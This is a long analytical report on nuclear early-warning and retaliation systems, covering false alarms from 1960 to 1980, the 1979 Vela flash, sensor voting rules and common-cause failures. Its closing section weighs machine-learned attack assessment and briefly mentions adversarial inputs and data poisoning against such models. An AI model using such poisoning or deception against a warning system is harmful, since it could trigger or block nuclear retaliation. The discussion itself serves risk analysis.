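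The U.S. Army also developed a detector for underground installations that recognized a nearby nuclear explosion and automatically switched on protective equipment, according to *Nuclear Bomb Alarm Systems*, an article in the magazine *Electronics*. The detector could not tell where the explosion was, but that hardly mattered because a false alarm would only have switched on the equipment unnecessarily. A launch order based on the same evidence would be far harder to justify.

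### False explosions in the 1965 blackout

On November 9, 1965, a power failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States. All the bomb alarms in the area should have shown yellow, but two of them, in different cities, showed red because of circuit errors. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's account, these readings were consistent with nuclear explosions having caused the blackout. The command center of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but the armed forces apparently did not.

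According to Time's contemporary article *The Northeast*, the Strategic Air Command and NORAD told the Pentagon's command center that eight major bases in the Northeast had suddenly switched to auxiliary power, and nobody could explain why. The article's description, headed "Calm in the Tank" after the center's nickname, supports the claim that the military stayed calm. The account of the red lights came later and relies on Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*.

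The photocells may have been as selective as the museum says. The fault lay in the circuits between the sensor and the map, so a test of the sensor alone would not have revealed it. The blackout also made the false signals more believable, because an attack would have cut the power too. People at the Pentagon could look for other explanations, but a circuit wired to treat two red lights as proof of an attack would have accepted the false signals.

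### Detectors on satellites

Satellites made the Bomb Alarm System unnecessary by the late 1960s. A few sensors in orbit can cover most of the Earth, and they don't depend on telephone lines near the target. American satellites detect nuclear explosions from a combination of light, electromagnetic pulse and radiation, and they can report where a weapon exploded and how powerful it was. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* says they are particularly useful for identifying a first strike in space, which ground-shock sensors would miss.

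They can also connect an explosion to a missile. If the flash comes at the end of an infrared track, each detection makes the other more credible. A flash with no track is harder to interpret, since it could come from a smuggled bomb, an accident or a missile that the warning satellites missed.

Even a double pulse is not always conclusive. In September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded one over the ocean between Africa and Antarctica. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House concluded that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, while other government analysts believed it did. Such a dispute can last for decades when nobody needs to act on the answer, but a retaliation system would need an answer within minutes.

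### False missile warnings that the rule stops

Requiring confirmation of a detonation gives complete protection against retaliating over a false warning of missile attack, provided the detonation sensors work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* lists many such warnings. In October 1960, the radar at Thule mistook the rising moon for dozens of Soviet missiles. In November 1979, a technician put a training tape into a live NORAD computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. A failed computer chip caused more false warnings in June 1980. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone President Carter about one of the 1979 or 1980 warnings when it turned out to be false.

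A state that strictly required proof of a nuclear explosion would not have launched in response to these displays, however convincing they were, or to the 1983 alarm in the Soviet Union.

American officers used the absence of explosions as evidence during the Cuban missile crisis. Just before 9 a.m. on October 28, 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. The overlapping radars that could have revealed the mistake were not operating. NORAD alerted its whole command, then learned that nothing had exploded at the predicted time. That afternoon, operators at another new radar, in Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. By the time NORAD's commander heard about it, nobody had reported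 an impact, and officers gave the warning little weight.

The Bomb Alarm System had been fully operational for eight weeks and may have helped to establish that Tampa was intact. The Moorestown alarm shows a practical strength of the rule. Each warning includes a predicted time of impact, and once that time passes without an explosion, the warning becomes much less credible.

Most false alarms can be cleared without waiting to see whether weapons explode. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* discusses four from after the Cuban crisis, and in three of them officers decided against responding because satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. Requiring proof of detonation would have been a second safeguard in those cases. It helps most when the satellites are wrong, as they were in 1983, or when several warning systems fail together.

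### Explosions that the planned answer does not fit

Sensors can show that a nuclear weapon exploded, roughly where, and with what power, but they can't identify its owner or the owner's intention, so they can't prove that the explosion was an attack.

A nuclear weapon that explodes in a country may be that country's own. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, but there have been many chances for it to happen. Blair (2014), discussing Eric Schlosser's research on weapon accidents, cites a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 to 1968, including 32 serious accidents. In January 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. Five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

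None of the 32 serious accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but that record alone cannot rule out a fairly high risk per accident. If each accident had the same independent probability r of a nuclear explosion, the chance of seeing none would have been (1 − r)³², which is still 5 percent when r is about 9 percent. Knowledge of how the weapons worked may justify a lower estimate of r.

An accidental nuclear explosion near a detector could look like an attack. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire near Thule, and its crew bailed out. The plane flew over the radar base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion, but the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's account says that engineers could not then guarantee that. It adds that a nuclear explosion would have turned the base's bomb alarm red.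 If the museum is right that the system closed in 1967, the alarm may already have been out of use, but any similar system would face the same danger.

The weapon may also belong to a third party. If a terrorist group or a smaller nuclear state exploded a bomb in Moscow, the sensors would correctly detect the explosion, but a retaliation plan directed at the United States would strike the wrong country. Analysts may be able to trace a bomb's origin from its debris, but collecting and studying samples takes far too long for a system designed to retaliate during an attack. Requiring a missile warning as well would keep a smuggled bomb from triggering retaliation, but it would also block retaliation after a real attack by weapons that the warning system did not detect, such as low-flying cruise missiles.

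Even a deliberate attack by the expected enemy may be too small to justify the planned retaliation. Khromov, the official who described the asteroid standard, said in a 2002 interview with Podvig that Soviet leaders might have left a single detonation unanswered. They could choose to hold back only if they were still alive. Podvig concludes that if contact with them was lost, somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the overall situation, but it is unknown whether the reserve crew could have treated one explosion differently from a hundred.

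Designers could require several explosions in different places. That would screen out most accidents and isolated bombs, but a decapitation strike might begin with one explosion over the capital. If the requirement were too high, the enemy could destroy the leadership and then attack the command posts and radio links before enough explosions had occurred to meet it.

### The price in time and surviving forces

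A state that waits for a nuclear explosion before retaliating loses most of an intercontinental missile's flight time, more than 20 minutes in which it could have launched an undamaged force. It loses much less time if the attack is a cruise missile from a nearby submarine, because it would have had little warning anyway.

How many land-based missiles the delay costs depends mainly on the attacker's accuracy. Let R be the distance within which a warhead destroys a silo, and C the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half the warheads land. If n warheads arrive independently, the silo's chance of survival is roughly

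s = 0.5^(n(R/C)²).

When C equals R, a silo survives one warhead half the time and two warheads a quarter of the time. According to a calculation in the notes to the 2001 book, the attacker would need six warheads to destroy it with more than 98 percent probability. If accuracy improves so that C is half of R, the silo has only about a 6 percent chance of surviving one warhead. A reasonable plan to wait can therefore become ruinous by the next decade, even if the defender's forces don't change. Soviet planners made their choice when American missiles were still too inaccurate to destroy most silos.

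Surviving missiles also need an order to launch. Command posts and communication lines would be among the first targets, as the 2001 chapter notes, so the order would have to go out when the network was weakest. The command rockets were one answer to this problem. Part of the hardening program of the early 1980s was meant to let a missile launch after warheads had hit neighboring silos.

The Soviet document on mobile launchers shows how much loss planners were prepared to accept. If 15 percent of the launchers could destroy 80 targets, the whole force could have destroyed about 530 at the same rate. By waiting, the Soviet Union would have lost about 85 percent of its mobile missiles' destructive capacity.

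Podvig thinks the force could still have deterred an attack after these losses, because the planned set of targets was small. Suppose a state must be able to destroy T targets to deter an attack, its full force could destroy N, and a fraction s of that force would survive. The state can wait as long as sN is at least T. By this standard, launching earlier would have added hundreds of targets but little deterrence. The document gives an estimate of what would survive, and Podvig infers that the planners considered it enough. This inference fits their decision around 1970 to ride out an attack. It would be less plausible if they had also needed to destroy American missiles still in their silos, since some or all of those would be gone by the time a late strike arrived.

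### An American proposal to delay the response

A president can also gain time without a machine that checks for explosions. James Winnefeld (2019) proposed an option he calls "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD and later served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argues that presidents facing a warning may believe they can only launch at once or do nothing. Either can be a disaster, depending on whether the attack is real.

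Under his plan, the president could order a response that submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out a few hours later. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, and could change the response in light of new information if it proved true. If an attack killed the president, the forces would carry out the original order. The president could still order an immediate launch when there was no doubt.

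Winnefeld answers two likely objections. The first is that bombers can already be recalled. He replies that they are a small part of the force and are rarely on alert. The second is that a delayed response makes land-based missiles unnecessary, since most would be destroyed. He would keep them as insurance against a technical failure in the other forces and for cases that call for an immediate launch.

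He stresses that his option is not automatic like Dead Hand, because the president makes the decision. But the plan mostly delays the execution of that decision. The president still gives an order during the alarm, and the response goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. Under the Soviet preliminary authorization, by contrast, nothing launches unless weapons explode and somebody then gives a launch order.

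The difference matters if a false warning coincides with a breakdown in communications. Under the Soviet procedure, the reserve crew would still not launch, because nothing had exploded, but under Winnefeld's plan the forces would carry out an order that nobody could withdraw. He acknowledges this risk but considers it extremely remote, because it requires a false warning, a presidential order, and the loss of either the whole command system or a president with no successor at hand. He thinks it far more likely, based on exercises he observed, that an uncertain president would make a tragic choice under time pressure. He may be right, but these failures are not fully independent, since a cyberattack could both produce a false warning and damage the communications needed to cancel the order.

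A state could combine the two approaches by forbidding its forces to carry out the delayed order until they had received a report of nuclear explosions. This would remove most of the risk that Winnefeld accepts. But a submarine would then have to receive the report after an attack that might have destroyed the transmitters, which brings back some risk of failed retaliation.

### Russia's declared grounds for nuclear use

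Russia's published doctrine allows leaders to use nuclear weapons before any explosion has occurred. In the 2020 text, Russia reserves the right to do so if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies. The 2024 revision added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". The newer wording is broader because it also covers aircraft, and both aircraft and missiles may carry conventional weapons.

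Because the wording of these texts may be intended to make an attacker less certain of what Russia would do, Podvig does not conclude from them that launch on warning is Russia's preferred option. He infers from geography and past practice that the old procedure has probably survived, but Russia could have changed it without announcing the change.

The texts also leave open what evidence the reserve crew needs before it may act in the leaders' place, because they only cover when the leaders themselves may decide to launch. Russia could let its leaders launch on warning and still require proof of nuclear explosions before the crew takes over.

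## Voting rules that combine several sensors

People and machines both rely on sensors for proof of a nuclear explosion, and any single sensor can be wrong. Designers therefore install several sensors and decide in advance how many must agree. How Perimeter combines its detectors is not public, but the arithmetic is the same for any system that counts how many sensors report an explosion.

### How the required number changes the errors

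A voting rule, written k-of-n, reports an attack when at least k of n sensors report one. Let f be the probability that a sensor gives a false report during some period without an attack, and m the probability that it misses a real attack. If the sensors err independently, the rule gives a false report with probability

P(false) = Σ C(n, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

and misses a real attack with probability

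P(miss) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − m)ⁱ mⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i sensors out of n. The first sum covers every case in which enough sensors are wrong at once, and the second covers every case in which too few sensors detect the attack.

In an invented example, each of three sensors has a 1 percent chance of a false report and a 10 percent chance of a miss.

| Rule | False report | Missed attack |
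|---|---|---|
| One-of-three | 2.97% | 0.1% |
| Two-of-three | 0.0298% | 2.8% |
| Three-of-three | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

If each sensor's 1 percent chance of a false report is a daily chance, a one-of-three rule gives a false report about once a month, two-of-three about once in nine years, and three-of-three about once in 2,700 years. But three-of-three also misses more than a quarter of real attacks. Only two-of-three gives fewer false reports and misses fewer attacks than a single sensor, so engineers have good reason to favor it.

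The designer also has to decide how close together in time the reports must be. The nine-year figure assumes that two false reports on the same day count as agreement. If they had to be within a minute of each other, independent errors would coincide only once in several thousand years. A window that short would be too strict for a system that detects both light and the slower ground shock. It also would not filter out errors that affect all the sensors at once.

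### Causes that sensors share

A common-cause failure occurs when one event makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy, and credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them. Bäckström, He and colleagues explain that these failures break the assumption of independence in reliability calculations, because the probability of one failure depends on whether others have happened.

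Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false reports come from a cause that affects all three sensors at once. The shared cause then produces a false report from all three with a probability of 0.1 percent, and each sensor keeps a 0.9 percent chance of its own error. Engineers call this approach the beta-factor model. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual, describes it as the most basic model because it assumes that a shared cause always makes every component fail.

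The probability of a false report is now about 0.124 percent under the two-of-three rule, four times the earlier figure, and about 0.1 percent under the three-of-three rule, a thousand times the earlier figure. If these are daily probabilities, the average wait for a unanimous false report falls from 2,700 years to less than three.

Most of the remaining risk of a false report comes from the shared cause. Even if ten sensors of the same kind all had to agree, they would still give a false report 0.1 percent of the time. Halving each sensor's own errors would lower the rate of false reports under the two-of-three rule only from 0.124 to 0.106 percent, while halving the shared cause would lower it to 0.074 percent. Because of the shared cause, moving from two-of-three to three-of-three would remove only a fifth of the false reports, and it would make misses almost ten times as likely.

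Misses can have shared causes too. If a tenth of them did, one-of-three would miss about 1.1 percent of attacks instead of 0.1 percent.

Shared causes of failure include electrical power and, less obviously, cooling. In the 1965 blackout, the loss of power coincided with circuit faults that turned two bomb alarms red. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes the old headquarters of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, where two burst water pipes caused significant outages in the winter of 2010–11. The building needed all three of its chillers, so if one stopped, the staff had to start shutting down computers.

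Software and data links caused the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. According to a memorandum to President Carter published by the National Security Archive, the warning system automatically sent the false attack warning of November 1979 to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several centers displayed an attack, but they were all repeating one input, so anyone who counted the displays as separate votes would have been badly misled.

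In June 1980, a fault in the communications link between NORAD and other command centers caused false warnings. NORAD continuously sent messages to check that the circuits worked, and each message had a field for the number of incoming missiles, normally filled with zeros. A failing chip put 2s in some of those places. On June 3 the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Officers there ordered bomber crews to start their engines, even though the data they could see directly from satellites and some of the radars showed no attack.

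A single natural event can also cause the same false reading in many copies of one sensor. Arms Control Wonk (2008) notes that sunlight reflecting off clouds can look like a launch to infrared satellites. A second satellite beside the first would have seen the same reflection, so Russia watched the American missile fields from two kinds of orbit with very different viewing directions.

The one-tenth in the example is invented, and a realistic value is hard to find. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, points out that such calculations treat failures as random events, but software does not fail at random. Three sensors running the same faulty program will make the same mistake whenever they receive the input that triggers it. Estimating how often that will happen requires knowing how often the input will occur, but if designers had foreseen the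 input, they would probably have fixed the program.

### Confirmation by satellite and radar

Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer weaknesses than copies of one sensor do. The American practice of seeking confirmation from two kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes it as a requirement that two different information sources confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. The usual pair is infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight on a cloud produces no radar track, and the moonrise that caused a false alarm on the Thule radar in 1960 would not have registered on a satellite as a rocket engine.

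In the invented example, suppose two unlike sensors have the same error rates as before, but only a hundredth of their false reports have a shared cause. If both must agree, the chance of a false report is about 0.02 percent. The chance is five times as high with three copies that must all agree, if a tenth of their false reports have a shared cause. The unlike pair also misses fewer attacks, 19 percent compared with 27.1 percent for the three copies.

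Dual phenomenology helped end the alarm of November 1979. As PBS explains, the radars could have detected missiles from nearby submarines and warheads that had risen above the horizon, and the satellites could have detected launches almost anywhere on Earth. Neither showed anything, so officers cancelled the alert. The check worked because the officers could consult the sensors without going through the computer that had produced the false attack.

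If satellite and radar data pass through one program before anyone sees them, a fault in that program can affect both. Richter and Tom see this danger in Chinese research on sensor fusion, which combines measurements from many sensors into a single assessment. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails and can be faster. But an officer who receives only the combined assessment may not be able to tell whether two kinds of sensor agreed or one dominated the result. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm requirement for dual phenomenology (confirmation by two different kinds of sensor), though they concede that the secrecy around its system makes this hard to judge. Their evidence is mostly technical articles, which show researchers' interests but may not reflect the rules that officers follow.

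A rule that requires two kinds of sensor to agree will miss any attack that either kind cannot detect. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and do not follow predictable ballistic paths, so a rule that requires both an infrared launch signal and a ballistic track would miss them. Confirmation also takes time, since radar detects a long-range missile many minutes after satellites do. Requiring proof of detonation avoids that delay, because detonation comes later anyway, but the different kinds of sensor may still disagree.

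### The Vela flash of September 1979

The best-known case of disagreement between sensors is the double flash that a Vela satellite detected on September 22, 1979. Investigators had months to study data from light sensors, seismic records, air samples and underwater microphones, but they did not resolve the disagreement.

The satellite, Vela 6911, carried two light sensors of different sensitivity. Both registered the double pulse typical of a nuclear explosion. After corrections for known instrument effects, their readings matched closely for the first pulse, but for the second they differed in strength by more than the sensors' design explained.

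The White House panel, led by MIT engineering professor Jack Ruina, had doubts mainly because of that discrepancy. It plotted the two sensors' readings against each other and compared the result with 12 explosions that the same satellite had recorded. The first pulse fitted the earlier pattern, but the second did not, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into both sensors. If so, both sensors falsely indicated a double flash for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure.

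Wright and De Geer dispute this reading in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. The panel's plots of the 12 earlier explosions stopped at the point where the two sensors normally begin to diverge, so the comparison was incomplete. The sensors also diverged during a French test in July 1974, although later in the signal. Most of the satellite's surface was solar panels, so debris from a collision would mostly have flown out of the sensors' view. They think an explosion seen by an aging satellite is the more likely explanation.

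The other evidence was just as mixed. Two other working Vela satellites recorded nothing, nor did two early-warning satellites with similar light sensors and partly overlapping views, though thick cloud or a blind spot could explain that. Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, report that air sampling and seismic records did not confirm an explosion, and that an apparent trace of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. However, the Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds typical of a nuclear explosion at sea and traced them to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south of Africa. De Geer and Wright (2018), in a companion article of the same title, cite radioactive iodine in Australian sheep as further evidence of a nuclear explosion.

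The experts also disagreed. Before Ruina's panel began work, a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists had judged the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, first offered odds of two to one in favor of an explosion, then joined Ruina's panel and signed its opposite conclusion. A Defense Intelligence Agency official called that conclusion a political "whitewash", since a confirmed Israeli or South African test would have embarrassed the Carter administration. Burr and Cohen favor the explanation that it was a nuclear test, and later technical work strengthens that case, but they describe the debate as still open.

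A voting rule would have produced an answer on the first day, but the answer would have depended entirely on the rule. A one-of-n rule would have reported an explosion, while a rule that needed most kinds of sensor to agree would have reported none. A rule that excluded sensors blocked by clouds would have had very few votes to count. Different kinds of sensor rarely share a false alarm, but one can easily miss a real explosion that another detects, so some disagreement is normal even when the explosion is real.

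### What to do with a silent sensor

In a nuclear attack, warheads destroy sensors, cut power and break data links. The designer must therefore decide whether a sensor that has stopped reporting counts as a vote that an attack is happening, a vote that it isn't, or no vote at all.

The table below lists the effects of the choice under a two-of-three rule with the invented error rates. "Absent" means that a majority of the sensors still working must report an attack. The last column applies when something other than an attack has silenced the sensors.

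| Sensors silent | Silence counts as | Missed attack | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 19% | 0.01% |
| One | Yes | 1% | 1.99% |
| One | Absent | 19% | 0.01% |
| Two | No | Certain | Impossible |
| Two | Yes | Impossible | Certain |
| Two | Absent | 10% | 1% |

In a two-of-three system, if a silent sensor counts as a no, an attacker can prevent retaliation by destroying two sensors before they report. If it counts as a yes, a blackout that silences two sensors is enough for the system to report an attack that no sensor has detected. Leaving silent sensors out of the count avoids both problems, but if an attack or an accident silences two, the result depends on the third alone, which is what the designers were trying to avoid. If all three are silent, there are no votes to count, and the designer still has to choose between yes and no.

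Counting a sensor's silence as a yes would be particularly dangerous in Perimeter, because silence from the leaders already counts as evidence of their destruction under the loss-of-contact condition. A communications failure could then satisfy two of the reserve crew's three conditions at once. If the system had been armed, the crew would have full authority to launch even though nothing had exploded.

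None of the three choices matches the value of silence as evidence. Suppose a sensor is out of service 1 percent of the time in peace but would fall silent in half of all attacks. Its silence is then 50 times as likely in an attack as in peace, compared with 90 times for a positive report from the example's sensors. A second silent sensor adds much less evidence, because a power failure may have silenced both. The evidence is stronger if the silent sensors have separate power and communications, or if each fell silent just as a missile was due to arrive.

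People can treat a sensor's silence as a third answer, distinct from "attack" and "no attack". The yellow lamp of the American Bomb Alarm System let them do this in the 1960s. A more elaborate Strategic Command instruction from 2011, which Hayes obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, requires units that give missile warning to regional commanders to immediately report any outage they expect to exceed two minutes, with its cause and the expected time of repair. The instruction also rates warning systems in general as green if they cover at least 75 percent of the threat area, yellow from 25 to just under 75 percent, and red below that. An officer who sees "no attack" beside a red rating therefore knows to give the report little weight.

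Gaps in coverage also make it harder to dismiss a false alarm, because a sensor that detects nothing is useful evidence only if it would have detected a real attack. Forden and colleagues warned in 2000 that Russia had one working geostationary early-warning satellite and large holes in its radar network. Its officers therefore couldn't use these systems to reassure themselves that no attack was under way.

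### Whether more sensors make the system safer

Designers might respond to all these problems by adding sensors, but Scott Sagan argues that redundancy can backfire. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* is about guards at nuclear facilities, though its reasoning is general. In a passage quoted on the website Farnam Street, he warns that an extra component can introduce an error that disables all the others, and that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".

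Sagan describes two further ways redundancy can fail. People may do less because they expect somebody else to do the job (social shirking), or take more risks because they feel protected (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as the number of guards grew, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that it is wrong to treat guards as independent technical components, and notes that the same issue arises wherever people do safety-critical work.

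The officers who read the sensors might examine an alarm less carefully if they know that three other command centers will examine it too. Overcompensation could be worse, since leaders who trust a vote among many sensors may arm the system on weaker evidence.

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, made a related argument about warning systems in 1987, which Hayes (2018) summarizes in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would all give false warnings on the same day unless they shared a way of failing. He worried more that people would draw the wrong conclusion from a mix of true and false data. He wrote that conflicting data were normal because the sensors were not precise enough, or calibrated closely enough against each other, to be likely to agree. Adding too many sensors could make both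 kinds of error more likely, because it would create more contradictions and make the system that processes them more complex.

The binomial formula doesn't account for this, because it applies only when the count is always correct and every sensor gives a clear yes or no. Under those conditions, an extra sensor never has to do harm, since it reduces misses if k stays the same and false reports if k rises by one. Carter was describing people and computers that had to interpret partial and inconsistent reports, and each new sensor gave them more to reconcile.

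Leveson adds that an accident can happen without any component failing. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief, expected signals. Following its specification, the software treated these signals as a sign of landing and shut down the engines too early. Three nuclear detonation sensors could likewise all respond correctly to the same unforeseen event, and voting would not prevent the resulting error because no sensor would be faulty.

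High-reliability theory, a school of organizational research, is more optimistic. It holds that organizations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in redundancy and train constantly. Normal-accident theory, on which Sagan draws, holds that accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts interact in complex ways and a failure in one quickly affects the rest. In the optimistic case that Hayes sets out for American nuclear command, the controls, sensors and decision process all have redundancy, and the parts are connected loosely enough to leave time to recover from a near miss. Supporters could cite November 1979, when direct contact with the sensor sites ended the alarm after six minutes. Sagan would point out that the alarm began while NORAD was testing software on a computer that also ran the live displays, and that ten fighters took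 off before it ended.

Both sides can cite the historical record, since false alarms kept happening and none led to a launch. For automation, though, how the alarms ended matters more than how many there were. People telephoned the sensor sites, noticed that displays disagreed, or waited for an impact that never came. The optimistic case relies heavily on people catching errors in these ways, and a circuit that launches as soon as k sensors agree leaves them no time to do so. That case therefore supports using a vote to inform officers more strongly than using one to replace them.

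### Setting the rule before an attack

Somebody has to choose k, and engineers must also set each sensor's threshold, such as how bright a flash must be to count. A lower threshold detects more explosions but also causes more false reports from lightning. According to the 2011 American instruction, the rate of false reports can be adjusted but not reduced to zero.

The right setting depends on what people will do with the report. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, the same instruction prioritizes speed and allows more false reports, because troops who take cover unnecessarily lose little. For attacks on North America, it requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes calls this requirement unrealistic because real information is usually degraded.

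The right k also depends on how likely an attack is when the sensors are voting. If a mistaken launch and a failed retaliation are equally harmful, the best rule for the three sensors with a shared cause is three-of-three when the probability of an attack is below about 0.1 percent, two-of-three when it is between about 0.1 and 50 percent, and one-of-three when it is above about 50 percent. Unless the engineers let someone change the rule, they have to choose one for both peacetime and the height of a war.

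The meaning of a positive vote also depends on how likely an attack already was. If the chance of an attack was one in a million, a positive two-of-three vote still leaves it below 0.1 percent, so the report is almost certainly false. If the chance was already 10 percent, the same vote raises it to about 99 percent. This is a strong argument for counting votes only after leaders have armed the system, provided that they armed it for good reasons and not because of an alarm with the same cause as the sensors' reports.

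Changing the settings during a crisis is risky. The American instruction normally requires operators of the regional warning system to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before they release a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This saves time when missiles may be coming, but it removes a safeguard when operators are under the most strain and most likely to expect an attack.

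Engineers can estimate how often a single sensor gives a false report from years of experience with storms, meteors and faulty circuits, but they cannot confirm from that experience that a unanimous false report is as rare as one day in a million. Even 15,000 days without one, about as long as Perimeter has been in service, would establish with 95 percent confidence only that the daily chance is below about 0.02 percent, which is 200 times one in a million.

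The probability of a miss is even harder to estimate. Engineers could calibrate sensors against nuclear tests, but a test is usually a single explosion at a known place, with the power on and the communication lines intact. Nobody has observed a large nuclear attack, in which one explosion may blind the sensors meant to detect the next. Any value for m in such an attack, and any estimate of how many sensors would stop reporting, is therefore an engineer's judgment made in peacetime and built into the equipment.

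Designers can leave some of that judgment to the reserve crew by giving them the individual reports, not just the result of the vote. The crew could then see which kinds of sensor had reported an explosion, which were working but had reported none, and which had stopped transmitting. They would need training to interpret a pattern that nobody has ever seen, and enough time to interpret it while the command rockets could still launch.

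## Using machine learning to judge whether an attack has happened

A machine-learned model could help the reserve crew interpret the sensors' reports by combining them to estimate the probability that an attack had happened. No public account of Perimeter includes such a model, and most of the evidence about how one might perform comes from American warning systems.

### Fixed rules and learned models

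Engineers can write a fixed rule in advance, such as "report an attack if two of three sensors register an explosion within ten minutes." Anyone can read the rule, and if it has ten yes-or-no inputs, engineers can check all 1,024 combinations. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls such if-then systems the "first wave" of artificial intelligence (AI) and notes that nuclear forces have used them for decades. These systems work well in predictable settings but often badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

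A learned model gets its rule from examples. Engineers label each example "attack" or "no attack", and a training program adjusts the weight of each signal until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest version, the model adds up the weighted signals and converts the total into a probability:

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)).

The x's are sensor readings, the w's are the learned weights, and b is the starting value before any readings are added. An engineer can inspect a formula like this. A deep neural network passes the readings through many layers of such sums, often with millions of weights, too many for a reviewer to approve or reject one by one. Engineers can test the network on examples, but not on every input it might receive.

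A machine learning model can use evidence that a voting rule discards. The rule counts a faint flash and a blinding one equally, while a model can consider the flash's strength and timing and whether the sensor has recently been erratic. It can also identify a faulty sensor by comparing its readings with its own history and with its neighbors, and it can sort through far more data than a duty officer could. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites this capacity as a reason to think AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Changing the voting rule usually reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

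By the 1970s, American warning satellites automatically distinguished the infrared signatures of missiles from the background (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists). A learned model would extend this to broader judgments, including whether detected launches amount to an attack.

### Training a model without real attacks

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American AI-enabled "dead hand" in 2019 and again in 2024, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They argue that the existing warning system already collects abundant data for training algorithms. The data come from missile tests, space launches, reflected sunlight and broken equipment. A model could learn from them to recognize when a missile has taken off or a sensor has failed.

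Such a model could have been useful in some past alarms. From January 1979 through June 1980, four American alarms went as far as a conference of senior officers. Two of them came from real objects, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to threaten North America. Rocket bodies fall and navies test missiles often enough to provide real examples for the model.

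No missile-warning network has ever recorded a nuclear attack, because the only two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, took place before such networks existed. Engineers would have to simulate attacks to train a model, and the model would learn their assumptions about how an enemy would strike, which sensors would fail and in what order. Testing the model on further simulations would show only how well it had learned those assumptions, and an enemy would have good reason to attack in a way that didn't fit them.

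A model trained on simulations could also mistake a simulated attack for a real one. When a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's displays in November 1979, such a model might well have assigned a higher probability than the officers did to the attack being real, because it would have closely resembled the training examples.

An enemy could also deceive the model. Horowitz and colleagues describe inputs designed to make a neural network confidently give a wrong answer, and "data poisoning", in which somebody corrupts the training examples. They concluded in 2019 that machine-learning systems were not mature enough to carry out nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since then, but there are still no records of real attacks to train a model on.

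### What an alarm means in peace and in a crisis

A model's alarm, like a sensor vote, means little when an attack is very unlikely. Suppose a model checks the sensors at regular intervals, detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks without an attack. Let p be the probability of an attack before the model has given its answer. By Bayes's rule, the probability after an alarm is

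P(attack | alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p)).

| Probability before the alarm | Probability after the alarm |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% |
| One in 100,000 | 9% |
| One in 10,000 | 50% |
| One in 1,000 | 91% |
| One in 100 | 99% |

In the first row, a million checks would include about one real attack and produce about 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. Improving detection from 99 to 100 percent would barely change that chance, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 9 percent.

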